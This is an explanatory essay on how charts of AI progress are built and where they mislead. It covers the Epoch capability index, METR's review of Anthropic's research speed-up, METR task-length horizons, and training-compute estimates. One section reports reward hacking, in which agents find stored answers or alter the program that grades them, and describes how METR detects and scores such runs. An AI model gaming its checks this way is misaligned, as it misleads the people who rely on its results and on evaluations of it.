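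Faults in the benchmarks carry over into the index because its curve does not account for lucky guesses or wrong answer keys. If faulty questions cap a test at 84%, a model that solves every sound question has a log-odds of only 1.7 on it, and a far better model would get the same capability score based on that test alone. The choice of tests also affects the index, since each benchmark counts separately. Splitting one benchmark into two halves would roughly double its influence without adding any questions.

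Developers may also train for the tests they advertise. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which at least one frontier developer had published a score with benchmarks that none had reported. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the advertised tests, equivalent to two or three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the difference could be chance. The groups had only 9 and 10 tests, too few to detect a modest amount of training for the test. A developer can also optimise for a benchmark without publishing its score.

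### A steady rise and a change of slope

The fitting procedure uses no dates, so it doesn't force capability to grow at a constant rate. From 2023 onwards, the capability of frontier models still rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The rate doesn't depend much on any one benchmark. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the model 100 times, the rate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of cases.

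If capability rises in a straight line, the odds of success on a given test multiply by the same factor every year. For a test with a slope of 2, a gain of 0.55 units a year triples the odds annually, so models would go from 25% to 50% in one year and from 50% to 75% in the next.

To look for a change of pace, the researchers fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, placed at the date that gave the best fit. That date was April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after, so the later slope was 1.95 times the earlier one. This was just short of the ratio of 2 they had set as their threshold for an acceleration.

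Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because a single line is the case where both slopes are equal. Random scatter can therefore produce a breakpoint where nothing has changed. To see how often this happens, Ho and colleagues simulated models and benchmarks with known trends. When the pace of all models doubled and the scatter was moderate, the method detected the change within two to three months. By then, the doubled pace has added 0.09 to 0.14 units more than the old pace would have. Detection took about four times as long at the highest level of scatter they tried as at the lowest.

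The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. Even if it caught every real doubling, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a 20% probability to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method only as a prompt for further investigation.

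The length of software tasks that AI can complete also began to grow faster in 2024, which lends some support to the break that year. The cause is less clear. Reasoning models are the obvious candidate, but the breakpoint falls several months before the first of them, o1, came out in September 2024. Because there are so few frontier models, the date could easily be off by that much.

*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an Epoch analysis of data to December 2025, similarly found that the best ECI score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. A later Epoch analysis, with data to September 2026, put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points more than GPT-5 in August 2025, which is a rate of about 16 points a year. The public index therefore shows one acceleration, in 2024, and a fairly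 steady pace in the two years after it. New results can shift old scores slightly, as when o1 went from 142.3 to 142.7 between editions of Epoch's tables, but not by enough to affect these rates.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

A public index includes only models that outsiders can test. In 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was able to look at unreleased ones. Anthropic invited METR's researchers to examine internal data and interview staff from 12 August to 29 October, and they published their conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

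Anthropic has its own version of Epoch's index, called AECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered other evidence and judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast overall as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

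In the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher partly because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. The difference between the two figures is small compared with the width of METR's interval.

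Charts that mix public and internal models also need to date every model by the same rule. Suppose capability rises by 15 points a year and a company releases each model three months after training it. If a chart dates the old models by release and the newest by the end of training, the newest will appear almost 4 points above the trend, even though progress has not sped up.

Anthropic's acceleration is hard to see in Epoch's public record of the whole frontier, which kept rising at 14 to 16 points a year. The two results can both be true, because a company that starts behind and catches up has to improve faster than the frontier for a while, even if the frontier's pace never changes. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a post on the writer Ramez Naam's blog, attributes much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration to catching up with the leaders.

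A single large jump could also account for much of the 1.9. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from a forecasting blog, estimates that Claude Mythos Preview brought more than eight months' worth of index gains two months after Claude Opus 4.6. If the same holds on Anthropic's index, that one step supplied at least six of the eleven or so extra months of progress that METR found. The economist Robin Hanson mentions a one-time jump among several sceptical readings of METR's result in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*. Others are that benchmarks are saturating, developers are training for the measures themselves, and developers have moved compute towards reinforcement learning. Several more releases at the faster pace would count against a single jump, but not against the other readings.

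METR acknowledged some of these problems. According to the news agency AP, METR cautioned that the speed-up may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and may not extend to messier work. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change. Infobae reports that METR was also concerned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

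### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. If the 80% applies to the extra 0.9 in the growth rate, AI contributed 0.72, and Anthropic would have moved about 1.2 times as fast as before without it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It found that staff used AI mostly as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions were still secondary.

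In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates, putting their own productivity with the best internal model at around 12 times what it would have been without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by the same factor.

One reason is that researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

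software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45.

Labour here includes work done by AI. If labour rose 12-fold and compute for experiments stayed the same, progress would be 3.9 times as fast, more than the top of METR's range. Making progress 1.9 times as fast through labour alone would take about 3.2 times as much labour. If labour and compute grew together, 1.9 times as much of each would be enough. Labour would then account for 55% of the acceleration, measured in logarithms, and any newly hired staff would account for part of that share.

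Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Accounting for this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. His argument is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, which concerns the compute used to train finished models rather than to run experiments. The disagreement is partly over what counts as a cause, because he thinks the company buys the extra compute in response to AI's help. It still matters for policy, because limits on experiment compute would slow progress more under his account than under METR's.

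According to *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they did not determine how much AI contributed. If they are right, the index would rise more slowly once spending stopped accelerating, whereas under METR's explanation better models could keep speeding up the work that produces their successors.

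Outsiders can't yet decide between these accounts. METR agreed that Anthropic could redact non-public information, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the company had withheld the exact causes of the speed-up because they were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

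## Charts of the length of task that AI can complete

METR, the nonprofit that investigated Anthropic, measures AI models by how long a skilled person would need to do the same work. This unit is easy to picture, whereas a point on the Epoch index has no meaning outside the index. METR's chart of these "time horizons" has become one of the best-known charts of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that researchers and businesspeople often repost it, usually to suggest that AI may soon replace many office workers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The measurement behind the chart is careful, but it covers less than many people who repost it assume.

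### Tasks, people and agents

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes humans.

The original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person a few seconds, and 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take from a minute to more than a day of work. The other seven were day-long research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. Every task is self-contained, and a program can grade the result.

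To find out how long the tasks take, METR pays professionals to attempt them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

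Failed attempts don't count toward a task's human time. If one person finishes in two hours, another finishes in eight and a third gives up after ten, the human time is four hours, the geometric mean of two and eight. Including the third person's ten hours would raise it to at least 5.4. Excluding failed attempts makes tasks that many skilled people can't finish look shorter than they are.

METR then connects the model to a harness, which it picks and adjusts using a small set of practice tasks. It runs the resulting agent six times on each task in a larger test set, with a limit on time and tokens for each run. Afterwards, staff check that the token limit was high enough and look for runs in which the agent cheated.

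The last step is to fit a curve to the results. If t is a task's human time, the predicted chance of success is

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here σ is the S-shaped curve from the Epoch index, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of the human time t lowers the log-odds of success by β.

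The Epoch index has to infer each benchmark's difficulty from models' scores, whereas METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so its results are in hours. This requires an extra assumption, that tasks which take people longer are also harder for models. The evidence for this was good in 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary with the same title as the paper, describes human time as a strong predictor of models' success. Models of the time almost always completed tasks that took people less than four minutes and rarely completed those that took more than four hours. METR's explanation was that agents seldom lacked the knowledge for a single step but had trouble stringing many steps together.

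To get a trend, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic axis against the models' release dates and fits a straight line through the models that were the best of their time:

log₂ h = a + d/T,

where d is the release date in days, a is a constant and T is the doubling time.

### The 80% horizon

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. A success rate of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, so the log-odds must equal ln 4, or 1.386. Setting β(log₂ h − log₂ t) to that value and solving for t gives

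t₈₀ = h × 2^(−1.386/β).

The result depends on the slope as much as on the 50% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that, on the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, or 3.42 doublings, so the slope β is 1.386/3.42, or about 0.41. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by a third.

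| Human time | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 15 minutes | 85% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The model's success rate declines very gradually as tasks get longer. If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its success rate would halve with each extra 4 hours and 49 minutes, and its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes instead of 27. The model fails more short tasks and passes more long ones than it would if its rate of mistakes were constant, so length is evidently not the only thing that makes a task hard for it.

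Charts drawn at different success rates can also show different amounts of progress. The Decoder remarked that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, though its 50% horizon was a record. Suppose an older model also had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, but a slope of 0.6. Its 50% horizon would be about 2 hours and 14 minutes. From that model to Opus 4.5, the horizon would more than double on a 50% chart but stay the same on an 80% chart. The difference matters less over longer periods, because METR finds very similar trends at the two rates.

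People who want to rely on an agent would often prefer a 99% horizon. The formula gives about seven seconds for Opus 4.5, but that number is too unreliable to use because it extrapolates the curve far from the point where the data constrain it. METR doesn't report the figure. Measuring a 99% horizon properly would take many more tasks, nearly all very short, and a handful of broken ones would ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks had faulty graders, a model that truly succeeds 99% of the time would appear less reliable than it is.

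### What the hours refer to

The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go. An agent with a five-hour horizon might take one hour to finish a task that takes a person five, or it might run for a day and fail.

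A model also doesn't reliably complete every task shorter than its horizon. According to its curve, Opus 4.5 fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is also an average over different kinds of task. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that included GPT-5's horizon as measured at the time. GPT-5 passed about a third of them on every run, failed about a third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent's chance of completing a particular two-hour task may therefore be close to 0 or close to 100%, and running it again after a failure may not help.

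A long task in METR's sense must also be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system for a week counts as a long task because each repair exposes a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

METR's human times come from people who are new to the project, as a newly hired employee or a freelancer would be. METR says that these times therefore probably overstate how long somebody familiar with the work would need. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions one estimate that the gap could be as large as tenfold.

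An error of this kind affects the trend less than the level. If every human time is three times too long, every horizon is too, and correcting the error lowers the line without changing its slope. The doubling time changes only if the proportional error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. Suppose a task listed as 100 times longer than another is really 40 times longer. A listed doubling is then a true increase of about 74%, and a doubling time of 89 days becomes 111.

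### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The horizons below come from the current suite, Time Horizon 1.1. METR published the values up to Opus 4.5 in January 2026. The value for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), published in April, after METR had corrected a mistake in its calculations.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
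| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

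The horizon grew about 90-fold in the 32 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. No plausible error in the human completion times could produce so large a rise, and chance could not either, because the two models' confidence intervals are far apart. The exact pace is harder to establish because METR's doubling times depend on the first year of data included in the fit.

| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the 1.1 rate |
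|---|---|---|---|
| from 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, with original-suite values before 2023 | 3.6-fold |
| from 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| from 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 89-day doubling time is the most quoted estimate and the least secure. It rests on the fewest models, and METR published no interval for it. Its start date also makes the trend look steeper. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version and 3.6 minutes for the November version, and Claude 3 Opus was still at about four minutes in March 2024. A line that starts in 2024 omits most of that flat year and begins just before horizons began to rise quickly. Starting in 2023 instead makes the doubling time about 50% longer.

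Neither start date is wrong, but the later one makes more sense if reasoning models changed the process for good, and a longer record makes more sense if further pauses like that of 2023 are likely. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January release, put the recent rate at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth means a doubling time of 110 days, noticeably longer than 89. The post also predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute and could no longer grow faster than the rest.

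METR defends the straight line, which represents exponential growth, because it fits better than the alternatives. Using models released up to March 2025, Kwa and colleagues compared it with linear growth and with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, and found that both fitted much worse. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve that levels off, since there has been no sign of a slowdown. The early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data would move the predicted ceiling enormously. This sensitivity is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from this chart, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

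### New tasks and a corrected fit

METR's changes to its method give a good idea of how much its results depend on that method. For Time Horizon 1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the suite to 228 tasks. Many of the tasks it updated or removed had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or were easy to cheat on. It also moved the tests to different software, Inspect.

The new task suite lowered the estimated horizons of the older models and raised those of the newer ones. The two versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57%, while GPT-5 gained 55% and Opus 4.5 gained 11%. The new estimates generally lay within the old confidence intervals, but together the changes made the trend steeper. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the original suite and 6.5 times on the new one. Since the models were the same, this difference came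 almost entirely from the measurement. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

The new software mattered less. METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and the new software and got nearly the same horizons, for example 116 and 119 minutes for o3. But on the old tasks, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old software, so some models are a little sensitive to which software is used. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6, even though an experienced team tried to hold everything else constant.

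On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting. The correction lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to a fifth. The mistake was in the regularisation, a penalty that prevents extreme fitted values when the data leave the answer open. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14½ hours in February to about 12 after the correction. This change is small compared with the uncertainty interval of 5 to 66 hours, but it equals about 24 days of progress at a doubling time of 89 days, or 36 days at a doubling time of 131.

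The penalty has the most influence on the strongest models, because the suite has so few tasks that they fail.

### Running out of hard tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and some that it usually fails. It had few tasks that Opus 4.6 usually failed. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

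Suppose a model passes 60% of the longest tasks in a suite, which take people 16 hours. Its 50% horizon must be longer than 16 hours, but how much longer depends on the slope of the curve beyond that point, where the suite has no tasks.

| Assumed slope β | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 23 hours |
| 0.4 | 32 hours |
| 0.2 | 65 hours |

The real intervals are lopsided in the same way. For Opus 4.6, the upper limit is more than five times the estimate, and the lower limit is a little less than half of it. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress at the 131-day rate. Lee concluded that the newest Claude was certainly better than its predecessors, but that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. David Rein of METR stressed at the time that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

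Time Horizon 1.1 made the estimate for Opus 4.5 more precise by raising the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which lowered the upper limit from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The added tasks were not enough for the next generation of models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The model's result of "at least 16 hours" therefore reflects the limit of what the tasks can measure, and a trend line should not treat it as an estimate. Naam reads Mythos Preview's 80% horizon off METR's chart as about four hours, which is better supported because the suite has plenty of tasks around that length.

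Another weakness of the long tasks is that METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Measuring is expensive, since a single attempt at a 16-hour task costs two days of a skilled professional's pay, and some attempts fail. But experts often misjudge how long a job will take. If their estimates for long tasks are generally too high or too low, the upper end of the chart stretches or shrinks, which changes the doubling time.

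METR's intervals don't include this error, because the human times stay fixed when METR calculates them. METR repeatedly resamples its task families, tasks and runs at random, refits the curve each time, and measures how much the resulting horizons vary. The intervals are too wide for comparing models. All the models take mostly the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises every model's horizon together, and two models can still clearly differ even if their intervals overlap.

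The formula also assumes that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, from seconds to days, which may not hold. Suppose that tasks of 10 to 80 minutes were all equally hard for models, perhaps because the longer ones mostly involve more typing. A slightly better model could then pass the whole group at once, and its true 50% point would rise by three doublings. The fitted curve would smooth over part of this jump and spread the error to other lengths. A fast doubling in one part of the chart may therefore reflect an uneven relation between task length and difficulty, as well as better models.

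### Passing a task by cheating

An agent can sometimes pass a task without doing the work, for example by finding the stored answers or altering the program that checks its answer. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches for it using language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review each suspicious run before deciding its score.

METR could count a run confirmed as cheating as a pass, count it as a failure, or leave it out. Suppose an agent passes half its runs on 16-hour tasks, and a fifth of those passes are cheats. If the cheats count as passes, its horizon is 16 hours. If they count as failures, its success rate on those tasks drops to 40%. If METR leaves them out, 40 of every 90 remaining runs are passes, or 44%. If the agent's success rate falls with task length as steeply as Opus 4.5's, and cheating has a similar effect at other lengths, the three rules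 give these results.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Success at 16 hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as passes | 50% | 16 hours |
| Left out | 44% | 11 hours |
| Counted as failures | 40% | 8 hours |

A cheat is useless to somebody who wanted the work done, which is a reason to count it as a failure. But an agent that takes a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there, so counting it as a failure can understate the agent's ability. In the example, the choice of rule changes the result by a factor of two, and the effect is larger when the slope is shallower. The choice also matters more if newer models cheat more often than older ones, because it then changes the trend as well as the level.

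### Tidy tasks

The usual objection to the chart is that its tasks are unlike most jobs. The tasks come with complete instructions and a definite test of success, and can be done without consulting anyone. Lee points out that in an ordinary workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal can change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result was good.

METR accepts most of this. In the original paper, agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their success fell substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Software that passes every test may still not be good enough for any project to want to include it. METR says an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs, partly because the tasks are tidy. Most jobs also require more background knowledge than the tasks do and fall outside the three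 fields covered.

METR has studied other fields separately and found similar exponential growth in horizons, but at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a single line labelled "AI" hides large differences between kinds of work. In March 2025, when the best horizon on software tasks was about an hour, METR wrote that models couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's.

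It is harder to tell whether the gap between benchmark tasks and practical work is stable. If the untidiness of practical work always divided the time horizon by ten, practical work would follow the chart 14 or 15 months later, at a doubling time of 131 days. If untidiness makes the horizon double more slowly, the gap widens every year, and the chart cannot be used to predict when AI will complete practical tasks of a given length. The companies' figures for their own research suggest that the gap is large, whether or not it is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks estimated to take two to four hours, well after benchmark horizons had passed 16 hours.

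The bias can occasionally run the other way. Agents wrote a working C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, when the best measured horizons were around half a day. A compiler is about as tidy as large tasks get, with an exact specification and thousands of ready-made tests. The horizon may be too low for jobs like that, although it is too high for an executive assistant's work.

### The update of November 2026

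METR reported in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less and that it would have to build much longer ones. The result came on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The tests focused on abilities relevant to AI research and development, which, according to the full title, "are getting harder to measure".

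The update adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The exponential growth continued on tasks that a program can check. The figures in circulation come from a report by The Information, relayed in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). According to that report, models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

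These numbers are third-hand, but they can be checked against the older chart. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, and Astra came out 283 days later. The horizon should have reached about 24 hours in that time at a doubling time of 131 days, or about 49 hours at 89 days. A 40-hour work week lies between the two, so the new result is consistent with the earlier trend. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, also falls between 89 and 131 days. The update is therefore no evidence of a further acceleration in 2026 or of the slowdown that the forum post predicted. The comparison is rough, since the two suites contain different tasks.

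The Epoch index provides another rough check. Naam cites a rule of thumb that a five-point rise on the index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At the index's recent pace of 14 to 16 points a year, the horizon should double about three times a year, or every four months. The two measures are consistent, but they are not independent, because the rule was derived from models that appear on both.

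Kwa and colleagues reported in March 2025 that task length was doubling every seven months, but Newsroom America and Faisal both say that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The shorter figures came from later data and later starting dates. A reader who takes four months as the original figure will think that the pace has hardly changed since the chart first appeared. MIT Technology Review said more generally that people often misinterpret the chart because the measure is complicated.

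METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse. In one, a model had to design a new evaluation of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI evaluations, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

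How much a count of zero successes rules out depends on the number of attempts. It also depends on the standard for success, since a busy evaluation researcher might reject most of the first drafts that colleagues propose.

A plausible cause of the contrast with coding is that developers train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and coding and mathematics have many such problems. No program can check whether a new research direction was worth choosing, and people may not know for years. If so, the rapid doubling applies to the kind of work that developers can train models on, which is also the kind that METR can most easily grade.

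Models' judgment may be improving even if their scores are not. A model whose designs have gone from hopeless to nearly useful still scores zero on a task that every model fails, so such tasks can't be used to measure a trend. Before anyone can chart progress in judgment, METR or somebody else will need tasks on which today's models sometimes succeed, and graders who agree on what counts as success.

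## Charts of training compute and efficiency

A chart of training compute shows how much computation went into training each model, not what the model can do, so it needs no tasks or graders. Most of its points are outsiders' estimates, so its accuracy depends on how those estimates are made.

### Two ways to count the operations

A dense language model uses all its parameters for every token, so its training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, the rule that gives 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3. Many newer models are sparse, which means they use only part of the network for each token, and the rule then applies to the active parameters alone. A comment on the forum post *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* puts DeepSeek-R1-0528, a Chinese reasoning model, at 37 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens. That gives

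6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

or roughly ten times GPT-3's compute.

The rule fails for image networks such as AlexNet, which apply the same small filters across an image and so use each filter's weights many times per image. For AlexNet, it would give less than a tenth of the right figure.

The other method starts from the hardware: chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation, which is the share of the peak speed that the chips reach in practice. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis better known as *AI and Compute*, works this out for AlexNet. Two graphics processors, each with a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second, ran for about 5.5 days (475,200 seconds), and OpenAI assumed a utilisation of 33%:

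2 × 475,200 × (1.58 × 10^12) × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP.

Counting the operations per image directly gives 4.9 × 10^17. The two methods agree less well for a program that searched for good network designs, where the hardware estimate was about 40% higher than the count. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

A threefold error in a compute estimate matters little on a logarithmic axis if the total rise is large enough. OpenAI's chart shows a 300,000-fold rise, or 18.2 doublings. If the estimate for the last system were three times too high, the true rise would be 16.6 doublings over the same period, and the doubling time would be 3.7 months instead of 3.4.

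### Three charts and their growth rates

The choice of models and dates matters more than the errors in the estimates. OpenAI's chart had about 15 well-known systems. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123, going back to 1952, in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They found that training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010, close to the pace of improvement in computer chips, and much faster afterwards. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* extended the record to May 2024 with three times as many estimates.

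| Chart | Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | selected large systems | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | about 11-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | milestone systems, without the largest | 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | large-scale systems only | late 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
| Epoch AI | notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1-fold |
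| Epoch AI | ten largest at any time | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.0 months | 5.3-fold |
| Epoch AI | notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 3.7 months | 9.5-fold |

Much of the disagreement comes from two 2017 systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their compute to simulate games for training data. They make a trend line steeper if it ends around 2017, as OpenAI's chart did, and flatter if it begins then. Among the ten largest models, Epoch AI found growth of 3.3 times a year since 2018 with the two systems included and 4.2 times without them.

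Sevilla and colleagues report that Alex Lyzhov, who studied the period after OpenAI's analysis ended, found that compute took more than two years to double between 2018 and 2020. GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If growth had continued at the rate OpenAI measured, GPT-3 would have used more than 500 times as much. Within weeks of OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018) had warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such fast growth would soon become unaffordable.

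When Sevilla's team limited its data to the period OpenAI had studied, it found a doubling time of 3.7 months, so the difference in dates explains most of the gap between OpenAI's 3.4 months and the team's 5.7. The team prefers another explanation, that a separate trend of very large models began in late 2015 and OpenAI mixed it with the older one. This explanation is less secure because the team decided by intuition which systems belonged to the new trend and looked for a statistical criterion afterwards.

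The high growth figure for language models mostly reflects catching up. Their training compute started small, matched that of the largest systems of any kind around 2020, and has since grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI still gave that rate in July 2026, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware.

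Growth in training compute of 4 to 5 times a year fits the next record-holders well. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at that rate gives between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest model of March 2023, and Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25. But Epoch made this calculation afterwards, using a rate it had fitted partly to GPT-4. With only the data from before GPT-3, the rate would have been 3.2 or 6.9 times a year, depending on the choice of models, and the prediction would have ranged from about 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

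### Why the chart is getting harder to keep

In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the record had kept growing 5 times a year, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either growth slowed or somebody trained a larger model and did not disclose the compute, and a chart of the record would look the same in both cases.

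The largest model is also no longer reliably the best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Each earlier whole-numbered generation had used about 100 times as much as the last. GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue that trend, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, while the compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year, which compounds to 56-fold over that period.

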